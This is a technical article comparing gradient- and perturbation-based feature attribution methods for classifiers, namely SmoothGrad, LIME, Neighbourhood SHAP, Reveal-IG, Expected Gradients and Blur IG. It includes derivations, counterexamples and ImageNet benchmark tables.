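Noise can be added to the baseline or to the image being explained, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Haug and colleagues, for instance, cite SmoothGrad as a source for the "Gaussian baseline", which they found competitive on tabular data. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad, also use it to smooth IG, but they add the noise to the explained image and leave the baseline unchanged. With a black baseline, the smoothed scores add up to $f_\sigma(x)$, the average output over the noisy images, minus the output on black, so black is still the reference.

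### Fitting a line to noisy copies

LIME, another widely used explanation method, needs no gradients. It runs the model on perturbed copies of an input, fits a simple model to the outputs and uses that model's coefficients as scores. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified version called continuous LIME, which draws the copies from a Gaussian centred on the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Standard LIME also weights the copies by their distance from the input, can favour models with few nonzero coefficients and by default divides each feature into bins.

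Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on average, continuous LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores. The proof depends on Stein's identity, which says that for a standard Gaussian $\varepsilon$ and a suitable function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\,h(\varepsilon)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right].$$

In one dimension this is integration by parts. The Gaussian density satisfies $\varphi'(u) = -u\,\varphi(u)$, so

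$$\int u\,h(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = -\int h(u)\,\varphi'(u)\,du = \int h'(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du,$$

where the boundary terms vanish because the density falls off so quickly. With several pixels, one does the same for pixel $i$ while holding the others fixed.

Now write $a = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ for a noisy copy and set $h(\varepsilon) = f(a)$. The derivative of $h$ with respect to $\varepsilon_i$ is $\sigma\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $a$. Stein's identity then gives

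$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i f(a)]}{\sigma} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is SmoothGrad. Continuous LIME looks for the intercept $b$ and slopes $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(a) - b - \textstyle\sum_i w_i(a_i - x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$. Because the noise in different pixels is uncorrelated, the equation for each slope involves only that slope, and its solution is $w_i = \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$. This is the right side of the formula above, so the two methods agree. Agarwal and colleagues also prove this for correlated noise, with the inverse of the covariance matrix in place of $1/\sigma^2$.

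The derivation above shows that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient of the prediction function when it averages signed gradients over Gaussian noise. The derivation does not cover averages of squared or absolute gradients, or averages over small samples. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), reports that Seo and colleagues reached the contrary conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

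The equivalence is less useful for photographs than for tabular data with few features. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on data with 2, 11 and 15 features, where the methods agreed after about 100 perturbations. But a least-squares fit for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values has 150,529 unknowns, so it needs at least that many noisy copies to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad computes a derivative for every pixel from each copy, and the number of copies it needs for a given accuracy grows at most logarithmically with the number of pixels.

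Smoothing also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues derive a limit of $G/(2\sigma)$ on how much the scores can change per unit of distance between images, where the gradient's length never exceeds $G$. This limit is too low. For $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, which exceeds the claimed $0.5/\sigma$. The proof omits a factor of two, and the corrected limit is $G/\sigma$. The conclusion that narrower noise allows less stable explanations still holds.

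### Slope and curvature

Stein's identity also gives an exact version of the result for averaged IG. Applying it to the gradient at each point on the line yields

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}_i] = -\sigma^2\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial^2 f_{t\sigma}}{\partial x_i^2}(x)\,dt.$$

This holds at any width, even for ReLU networks, because smoothing removes their kinks. So averaged IG depends on the curvature of the smoothed classifiers, while SmoothGrad gives the slope of one of them.

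| Function and input | Averaged IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| $5x$, anywhere | 0 | 5 |
| $x^2$ at $x = 0$ | $-\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| $x^2$ at $x = 1$ | $-\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| $\max(0,x)$ at $x = 0$ | $-0.40\sigma$ | 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each pixel | 0 | 1 |

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* why SmoothGrad gives zero in the second row. Any function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we reverse every displacement from the image, and an even part, which stays the same. With symmetric noise, the gradients of the even part cancel, so only the odd part remains. They consider this a problem because an attribution should reflect the total contribution. Averaged IG has the opposite problem because it keeps only the even part.

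In SmoothGrad, each noise width favours variation on a particular scale, because differentiation amplifies rapid wiggles in the output and smoothing suppresses them. For $f(x) = \sin(\omega x)$ at $x = 0$, SmoothGrad with noise width $\sigma$ gives $\omega e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is largest when $\omega = 1/\sigma$. Changing the width can therefore reverse the ranking of two inputs. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \tfrac12\sin(10x_2)$ at $(0,0)$, the scores are 1 and 5 without noise, but 1 and 0.06 with $\sigma = 0.3$.

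Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this analysis to averages of squared gradients, but the extension looks doubtful. Their formula makes rapid variation disappear, but squared gradients can't cancel each other out. For $\sin(\omega x)$, the average squared gradient approaches $\omega^2/2$ as the noise widens.

### Weighting real images by distance

Noisy copies of a photograph are not photographs. Neighbourhood SHAP, the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps real data as references but gives more weight to those near the input. To compute $v(S)$, the expected output when we keep the pixels in $S$, it draws references $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(L)}$ from the data and takes a weighted average:

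$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_l w_l\,f\big(x_S, r^{(l)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_l w_l}, \qquad w_l = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\bar S} - r^{(l)}_{\bar S}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The distance covers only the pixels that the reference replaces. The usual Shapley formula then turns these values into scores, which add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output in the neighbourhood.

This is a self-normalised importance sampling estimator. Importance sampling draws from one distribution, here the whole dataset, and reweights the draws to represent another, here the neighbourhood. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids computing the neighbourhood's normalising constant. The estimator is biased for a finite sample, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call it unbiased. With a single reference, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the output on that reference, however far it is from the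 image being explained. The bias shrinks as the number of references grows.

The formula also has the form of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator from kernel regression, which predicts the value at a point by averaging the values at nearby points, giving closer points more weight. When no pixels are kept, $\hat v(\emptyset)$ is the kernel regression prediction of $f(x)$ from the outputs on the references. The scores therefore divide up the difference between $f(x)$ and this prediction.

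The method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues can give a nonzero score to a pixel that the model ignores, because its weights depend on which pixels are missing. They say that the method keeps the properties of ordinary Shapley values with marginal replacement, which include a zero score for ignored inputs. For a counterexample, suppose we explain $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ at the input $(0,0)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and the references $(0,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. When both pixels are missing, the first reference is much closer to the input and $\hat v(\emptyset) = 0.96$. When only pixel 2 is missing, the references are equally close and the average falls to 0. Pixel 1 therefore gets a score of −0.48. Giving each reference a single weight, based on the whole image, would prevent this.

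One experiment tested whether Neighbourhood SHAP resists deception. The model predicted reoffending from race alone when its input looked like real data, and from an irrelevant column when the input looked like a mixture of two people. Ordinary Shapley values rely on such mixtures, so they gave credit to the irrelevant column. On average over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave race a larger share of the credit and was less affected by the deception. This makes sense, because a mixture of two similar people looks more like real data.

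In the only image experiment, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained why a network classified handwritten digits as "8", using 100 images of threes and eights as references. They weighted the references in DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. The largest scores lay closer to the strokes than they did with unweighted references. Removing pixels according to the weighted scores changed the odds of a "3" slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

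They also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the Shapley values of neighbouring inputs, each computed against the whole dataset. Like SmoothGrad, it smooths the explanation and leaves the reference unchanged.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

With a very wide neighbourhood, all references get nearly equal weight and Neighbourhood SHAP becomes ordinary SHAP. As the width shrinks, the neighbourhood average approaches $f(x)$ and the scores approach zero, but only with an unlimited supply of ever closer references. With 100 digits, a tiny width puts almost all the weight on the nearest one, so the method compares the image being explained with that single digit.

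Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing the width so that the nearest 25% of references get at most 75% of the weight. They also recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths. This takes little compute because only the weights change and the model needn't run again, whereas with Gaussian noise each new width requires new runs. Their plots divide the scores by their standard deviation to make different widths comparable. The unscaled total is also worth checking, since rescaling can make scores look substantial when the output hardly differs from the local average.

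Goh and colleagues tried a wide range of $\sigma$ values for Gaussian noise on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with random pixels and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A smaller area means the output fell faster. The pixel values were normalised in the usual way, so $\sigma = 1$ is roughly the standard deviation of the data.

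| Noise width $\sigma$ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

Very narrow and very wide noise both did about as badly as IG with a zero baseline (23.63 and 22.87). Goh and colleagues argue that narrow noise fails because the noisy copies can all stay in the same linear region of a ReLU network, where the gradients are identical and averaging them changes nothing. Murphy and Shrestha, whose noise narrows in stages, also found that the maps lost focus when the final width fell below about 1/8.

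The size of these regions varies between images, so Goh and colleagues also searched for the best width for each image. This reduced the areas to 19.55 and 19.30, but some improvement was guaranteed because the search minimised the same area they reported. When they instead chose the width that gave the smoothest map, the areas were 22.14 and 22.52, worse than with a fixed width of 0.3. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose matching the width to the scale on which the classifier's output varies, but their rule relies on the doubtful formula for squared gradients.

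A noise width that seems small for one pixel can put noisy copies of a whole photograph far from the original. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a noisy copy of a photograph with 150,528 values is about $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$ away from the original. This distance has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the noisy copies form a thin shell around the image and practically none lie close to it.

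Euclidean distance is also a poor guide to which photographs are similar. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves a photograph just as far as adding that noise, although the brighter copy looks natural and the noisy one looks grainy. (Noise that follows the statistics of real images would look less artificial.) Moving a striped cat slightly to the left can change most of its pixels, so a photograph of a different animal against the same background may be closer to the original.

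Exponential weights add to the difficulty because they can magnify small differences in distance. Suppose that two references lie at distances of 100 and 101 from the image. The farther one gets 98% of the nearer one's weight with $\sigma = 100$, 13% with $\sigma = 10$, and practically none with $\sigma = 3$. A difference that may only reflect the lighting can therefore decide which photograph serves as the reference. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout and warn that it can mislead in high dimensions. They suggest learning a distance from the data, for instance with random forests, which count two inputs as similar if many decision trees sort them into the same group.

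## A gradual path from broad noise to the image

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, follows a path from noise matched to a whole dataset to noise centred on one image. The starting noise does not depend on the image being explained. The method gradually moves the centre of the noise towards that image and narrows its spread. It tracks the classifier's average output along the path, and each pixel's score is its share of the total change in that output.

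### Mean and width as path coordinates

At each point on the path, Reveal-IG draws every pixel value independently from its own Gaussian,

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

Murphy and Shrestha call this a **probe distribution**, and what they follow along the path is the classifier's average output over it:

$$G(\mu, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}[f(z)].$$

The path begins at $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$, which roughly matches the mean and variance of normalised training images. It ends at $\mu_i = x_i$ and $\sigma_i = \sigma_{\text{final}}$, where $\sigma_{\text{final}}$ is 0.25 in the main experiments. This final noise has a standard deviation of about 14 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

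Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the path. By the chain rule,

$$G'(t) = \sum_i \Big[\mu_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i} + \sigma_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\Big],$$

where the primes denote rates of change with respect to $t$.

The score $a_i$ of pixel value $i$ is the integral of its bracket from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. The first term in the bracket gives the mean part of the score and the second gives the variance part. Integrating both sides proves completeness, just as it did for IG:

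$$\sum_i a_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma_{\text{final}}\,\varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\varepsilon)],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The proof works for any coordinates, so it doesn't matter that these are means and widths instead of pixel values. Murphy and Shrestha use $\log \sigma_i^2$ as the second coordinate, but this gives the same scores for the same path.

To compute the derivatives, write $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$. Then

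$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right] = \sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i^2}\right].$$

The last step uses Stein's identity. For ReLU networks, the final expression refers to the curvature of the smoothed output. The mean part therefore adds up slopes, which SmoothGrad measures at a single width, and the variance part adds up curvatures. Averaging IG over noise around the image leaves only the curvatures.

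The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Divide the path into 50 steps, each with its own means and widths.
2. At each step, draw 10 noise images $\varepsilon$ and form $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the classifier on each $z$ and compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel value.
4. Multiply each gradient by $\Delta\mu_i + \varepsilon_i\,\Delta\sigma_i$, where $\Delta$ denotes the change over the step, and average over the 10 draws.
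5. Add up the results over all the steps, then over the three colour channels of each pixel.

This takes 500 gradients. On ResNet-50, Murphy and Shrestha report about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG with 50 steps.

### A pixel of average colour

For a classifier with one pixel and output $f(x) = x^2$, the average output is $G = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$. The two parts of the score are therefore

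$$\int_0^x 2\mu\,d\mu = x^2, \qquad \int_1^{\sigma_{\text{final}}} 2\sigma\,d\sigma = \sigma_{\text{final}}^2 - 1.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{final}} = 0.25$, the variance part is −0.94 for every image.

| Pixel value | Mean part | Variance part | Reveal-IG score | IG with the mean-colour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.94 | 3.06 | 4 |

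IG with a mean-colour baseline gives zero to a pixel of exactly average colour, but Reveal-IG gives it −0.94, because learning that the pixel is average lowers the expected output from 1 to about 0.06. The pixel with value 1 scores almost zero because the model's output for it, 1, is also the average output over the starting noise.

The variance part is zero for a pixel that affects the logit linearly, so average-coloured pixels can still score zero. Murphy and Shrestha report only the sum of the two parts, so it isn't clear how much the variance part contributes for real photographs.

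### The same integral as Expected Gradients

Murphy and Shrestha distinguish their method from Expected Gradients. Their method integrates an average output, while Expected Gradients averages over paths through individual images. However, their definitions imply that the two methods are equivalent for one choice of path.

Take the formula of Erion and colleagues and replace the training images with noise from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, meaning that every pixel value is an independent standard Gaussian:

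$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\alpha}\left[(x_i - \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right].$$

At a given $\alpha$, the classifier receives images with mean $\alpha x$ and standard deviation $1 - \alpha$. Now use $\mu_i = \alpha x_i$ and $\sigma_i = 1 - \alpha$ as the path for Reveal-IG. As $\alpha$ increases, the mean changes at a rate of $x_i$ and the width at a rate of −1. Substituting these rates into the definition of the score gives

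$$a_i = \int_0^1 \left(x_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right]\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - \varepsilon_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right]d\alpha = \mathrm{EG}_i.$$

The last equality holds because $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

With other schedules, each noise image $\varepsilon$ still follows a curve $\mu(t) + \sigma(t)\varepsilon$ through pixel space, and the Reveal-IG score is the average of the gradient integrals along these curves. So for images, describing the method as a path through distributions mainly changes how we think about the calculation.

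What remains new, compared with Expected Gradients on Gaussian noise, is the shape of the curve and the point where it stops. Several methods differ only in how the width changes while the mean moves in a straight line from 0 to $x$:

| Width along the path | Resulting method | The scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | IG with the mean-colour baseline | $f(x) - f(0)$ |
| Falls linearly from 1 to 0 | Expected Gradients with Gaussian noise | $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\varepsilon)]$ |
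| Falls from 1 to 0.25 | Reveal-IG | $\mathbb{E}[f(x + 0.25\varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\varepsilon)]$ |
| 1 throughout | IG on the smoothed classifier $f_1$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\varepsilon)]$ |

In Reveal-IG, the schedule for the means and widths determines the reference, the path and the perturbation distribution. Sarpong and Commey treat these three as separate choices.

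Murphy and Shrestha don't give a formula for the image schedule between its two endpoints. They describe a linear narrowing in their synthetic tests as matching Reveal-IG, though their use of $\log\sigma^2$ as a coordinate might suggest that the logarithm falls linearly instead, so that $\sigma(t) = \sigma_{\text{final}}^{\,t}$. If the image version narrows linearly, as in those tests, each noise image moves in a straight line from $\varepsilon$ to $x + \sigma_{\text{final}}\varepsilon$, and the method is ordinary IG from a noise baseline to a noisy copy of the photograph, averaged over the noise.

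The choice matters when pixels interact. Suppose the output is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ and the image is $(0, 1)$, so the first pixel has the average colour. The average output is $(\mu_1^2 + \sigma_1^2)\mu_2$, which gives these scores:

| Path | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width falls linearly to 0 (Expected Gradients) | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Width falls linearly to 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.438 | 0.063 |
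| Logarithm of the width falls linearly to that of 0.25 | −0.276 | 0.338 | 0.063 |

The last two rows have the same endpoints and the same sum, but their individual pixel scores differ by about a quarter. Reproducing a Reveal-IG map therefore requires the schedule as well as the final width.

### Stopping before the noise is gone

If the final width is above zero, the scores explain the average logit on slightly noisy copies of the photograph. They leave out the logit on the photograph minus this average. For $f(x) = x^2$, that difference is −0.0625 when the final width is 0.25.

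Continuing the path until the noise disappears would account for the difference. The extra stretch is the same as IG averaged over narrow noise around the image, so it would add only curvature to the scores. Whether to include it depends on what the user wants to know. If a tiny amount of noise greatly changes the logit, they might want to know which pixels are responsible, and stopping early would hide this.

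The fixed final width of 0.25 is the same for every image, although some predictions tolerate more noise than others. Murphy and Shrestha also try an adaptive width, which is the largest $\sigma$ between 1/256 and 1 for which

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)] \geq 0.95\,f(x).$$

They estimate the average from 10 noisy copies and find the width by binary search. When the search succeeds and the logit is positive, the average logit at the end of the path is at most 5% below the clean one, apart from sampling error. The fixed width does not guarantee this.

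One problem is that 5% of a logit has no fixed meaning. Adding 10 to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises a logit of 10 to 20, which doubles the permitted fall from 0.5 to 1. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can therefore get different final widths and explanations. Limiting the fall in probability instead would avoid this. Binary search also assumes that the average logit falls steadily as the noise widens, which may not be true for every image.

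### Tests in two dimensions

Murphy and Shrestha first tried the method on functions with two inputs, where they could map the scores for every possible pair of values. Completeness fixes the sum $a_1 + a_2$, so they plotted the difference $a_1 - a_2$, which shows how each method divides the total. On a function resembling XOR, which responds to one input or the other but not both, IG and Reveal-IG gave similar maps. The maps differed more on checkerboards and rings.

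The clearest difference was that IG casts "shadows". In one test, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in the output around a circle centred on the origin and recorded the scores at $(1,1)$. The bump stayed far from $(1,1)$, but the IG scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. The Reveal-IG scores also changed, but less.

A Gaussian bump of height 1 illustrates why. Suppose its centre is one standard deviation to the side of the midpoint of the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The output rises and then falls along the line, and these changes cancel. But the sideways slope always points towards the bump, so it adds up. IG gives the two inputs scores of −0.76 and 0.76, even though the output is practically zero at both ends. Making the bump narrower doesn't reduce these scores, because its slope becomes steeper in proportion.

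Averaging over noise spreads the bump out. If the bump has a standard deviation of 0.1, noise of width 0.6 lowers its peak to under 3% of the original height. This is why shadows are weaker in Reveal-IG. Expected Gradients with Gaussian noise has the same advantage because, by the equivalence above, it averages over the same kind of noise.

Another test used a function that depends only on the distance from the origin. Around a circle, the Shapley scores varied with the angle in a more complicated way than the IG or Reveal-IG scores. Murphy and Shrestha suspected that this came from revealing each input all at once, so they divided the reveal into $k$ smaller steps and averaged over all the orders. As $k$ grew, the pattern became simpler and closer to that of Reveal-IG. The test shows that the size of the steps affects the scores, but it doesn't show which scores are better. They also note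 that dividing the reveal makes the explanation depend on how the steps are chosen, a choice that ordinary Shapley values don't require.

### Results on ImageNet

The main image experiment used 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one from each class. Murphy and Shrestha explained the true class if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.05, and otherwise explained the most likely class. They ran four tests on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

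Two of the four columns show results from insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove pixels in order of attribution, using a blurred copy of the image as the replacement. Each value is the insertion result minus the deletion result. "By size" ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, and "by positive score" ranks only the pixels with positive scores. "In object" is the share of positive attribution inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. "Random subsets" is the correlation between the summed scores of randomly chosen pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Higher is better in all four columns, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

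**ResNet-50**

| Method | By size | By positive score | In object | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 | 0.518 ± 0.018 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 ± 0.006 | 0.086 ± 0.005 | 0.505 ± 0.017 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.567 ± 0.016 | −0.001 ± 0.004 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 | 0.579 ± 0.016 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
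| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 ± 0.008 | 0.100 ± 0.006 | 0.614 ± 0.016 | 0.021 ± 0.004 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 | 0.566 ± 0.017 | 0.003 ± 0.004 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | 0.596 ± 0.015 | 0.080 ± 0.004 |

**ViT-B/16**

| Method | By size | By positive score | In object | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.164 ± 0.012 | 0.209 ± 0.011 | 0.471 ± 0.016 | 0.023 ± 0.004 |
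| Expected Gradients | 0.149 ± 0.011 | 0.198 ± 0.009 | 0.444 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.326 ± 0.014 | 0.053 ± 0.009 | 0.528 ± 0.016 | −0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Guided IG | 0.225 ± 0.013 | 0.243 ± 0.011 | 0.514 ± 0.015 | 0.034 ± 0.004 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.280 ± 0.013 | 0.260 ± 0.012 | 0.536 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.004 |
| Blur IG | 0.366 ± 0.013 | 0.269 ± 0.010 | 0.524 ± 0.015 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
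| Reveal-IG | 0.377 ± 0.014 | 0.495 ± 0.015 | 0.555 ± 0.015 | 0.081 ± 0.004 |

Guided IG chooses a path that avoids large gradients, and Integrated Decision Gradients gives more weight to the parts of the path where the logit changes quickly.

Reveal-IG ranked first or second in every comparison. It led by a wide margin in the two columns that use the sign of the scores, "by positive score" and "random subsets", where its intervals were far from those of any other method. In the other two columns, it roughly matched the best competitor. Murphy and Shrestha conclude that its main strength is distinguishing pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it.

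That seems right as a comparison between these methods, but the correlations for random subsets are tiny. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so the scores hardly predict the effect of removing a random set of pixels.

The comparison with Expected Gradients also changes several things at once. Expected Gradients used real photographs as references instead of noise, and it took 50 draws from a pool of only 100 training images, while Reveal-IG used 500 noise samples. Erion and colleagues themselves used 100 draws even for the much smaller images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Expected Gradients with 500 draws of Gaussian noise would have been a better control, because it would differ from Reveal-IG only in the curve and endpoint.

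Murphy and Shrestha also tested a version for tabular data, which starts from the observed values of each column and gradually puts more weight on those near the value in the input being explained. Because only the weights change, this version has no equivalent path through individual inputs and also works for models without gradients. On three datasets, KernelSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, did better than Reveal-IG when they restored features in order of their signed scores. Reveal-IG's scores were more stable than KernelSHAP's under small changes to the input.

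### How much the final width matters

Without that control, the best evidence about the source of the improvement comes from varying the final width on ResNet-50:

| Final width | By size | By positive score | In object | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.104 ± 0.007 | 0.124 ± 0.006 | 0.537 ± 0.017 | 0.035 ± 0.004 |
| 1/16 | 0.170 ± 0.008 | 0.194 ± 0.008 | 0.576 ± 0.016 | 0.070 ± 0.004 |
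| 1/8 | 0.185 ± 0.008 | 0.217 ± 0.009 | 0.585 ± 0.016 | 0.075 ± 0.004 |
| 1/4 | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | 0.596 ± 0.015 | 0.080 ± 0.004 |
| 1/2 | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.227 ± 0.009 | 0.606 ± 0.015 | 0.072 ± 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.170 ± 0.008 | 0.177 ± 0.008 | 0.597 ± 0.016 | 0.054 ± 0.004 |
| Adaptive | 0.191 ± 0.008 | 0.219 ± 0.009 | 0.609 ± 0.015 | 0.067 ± 0.004 |

At 1/256, almost no noise remains at the end of the path. If the width falls linearly, this row is nearly equivalent to Expected Gradients with Gaussian noise, the missing control. It does somewhat better than Expected Gradients with photographs, but stopping at 1/4 instead almost doubles the result for positive scores and more than doubles the correlation for random subsets.

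If the logarithm of the width falls linearly instead, the row is harder to interpret. Half of the path to 1/256 would then have noise narrower than 1/16, compared with the last 6% under a linear schedule. Changing the endpoint would also change how much of the path has speckled gradients.

With a final width of 1, the noise never narrows, so the variance part is zero and the row doesn't have this ambiguity. If the means move in a straight line, the method is IG with a mean-colour baseline on the smoothed classifier $f_1$. Pixels of average colour again score zero. This version still beats every competing method in the two columns that use signs, with 64% of Reveal-IG's improvement over IG for positive scores and 56% for random subsets.

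So more than half of the improvement in these two columns doesn't depend on narrowing the noise. It probably comes from averaging the gradients over wide noise, although part of it could come from using 500 gradients where IG used 50. Narrowing to 1/4 helps further, but gradually revealing the image explains less of the result than you would expect from the name.

The fixed width of 1/4 did best in three columns, and the adaptive width did best in the fourth by a margin well within the uncertainty. Murphy and Shrestha appear to have compared the widths on the same photographs they used for the main results. This slightly favours the width they chose, but it can't account for the large leads, since a width of 1/2 gives similar numbers and 1/4 also worked on ViT-B/16.

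They also measured when attribution builds up along the path, using 100 photographs. IG, Guided IG and Blur IG accumulated most of it early, while Reveal-IG accumulated most of it late, when the samples resemble the image. They take the late accumulation as a sign that parts of the path far from the image have less influence. But the timing depends partly on how one measures progress along the path. Moving quickly through the first half of the same curve and slowly through the second would shift the accumulation earlier without changing the scores.

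### A path through blurred copies

Blur IG, one of the stronger competitors in these tests, also starts with little information about the image, but uses blur instead of noise. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced the method, which starts at a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually reduces the blur. Large shapes therefore appear before texture, whereas ordinary IG with a blurred baseline fades in coarse and fine detail together.

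Let $L(\alpha)$ be the image after a Gaussian blur with variance $\alpha/2$ in each direction. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = -\int_0^{\alpha_{\max}} \frac{\partial f}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The minus sign is there because the path runs from the most blurred image back to $\alpha = 0$. Xu and colleagues leave it out of the sum they print for computing the integral. Completeness holds, as it does for any path, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(L(\alpha_{\max}))$.

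Blurring spreads brightness in the way that heat spreads through a metal plate, according to the diffusion equation

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac14\nabla^2 L.$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ is positive where a pixel is darker than its surroundings and negative where it is brighter, so a pixel receives attribution at a given level of blur only if it stands out from its surroundings at that level. The levels where most attribution accumulates also show which scale the classifier relies on. For a steel arch bridge, Xu and colleagues found that most of the attribution accumulated as the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 to 3 pixels, so coarse shapes were enough. For a Maltese dog, it accumulated between 3 and 0, probably because telling breeds apart requires fine detail. Reveal-IG can show how much noise a prediction tolerates, but it doesn't separate coarse from fine detail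 in this way.

The theoretical argument for blurring is that it shouldn't create new structure in the image. As the blur increases, the brightness at a local peak never rises and the brightness at a local dip never falls. The Gaussian is the only blur that has this property and meets a few other conditions, such as treating all directions alike. Fading an image to black can deepen existing dips, and fading it into random noise creates new peaks and dips. Xu and colleagues blame these changes for spurious scores in the background of a starfish photograph.

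A guarantee about brightness doesn't fully apply to what the classifier recognises. Xu and colleagues followed the path for photographs of lemons and recorded the last wrong class before the prediction settled on "lemon". The most common was "ping-pong ball", so removing a lemon's texture can create evidence for another round object. Across 100 classes, the last wrong class was an average of 8.59 steps from the true one in a hierarchy of word meanings, slightly closer than the 9.17 steps with a random-noise baseline.

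Xu and colleagues also say that Blur IG removes the need to choose a baseline, but the user still has to choose the maximum blur. Murphy and Shrestha used a maximum standard deviation of 10 pixels because the software's default of 50 did worse in all their tests. A photograph blurred by 10 pixels still shows its large shapes, so Blur IG leaves out the coarsest information and doesn't attribute whatever the classifier already recognises in those shapes. Reveal-IG leaves out the finest information instead.

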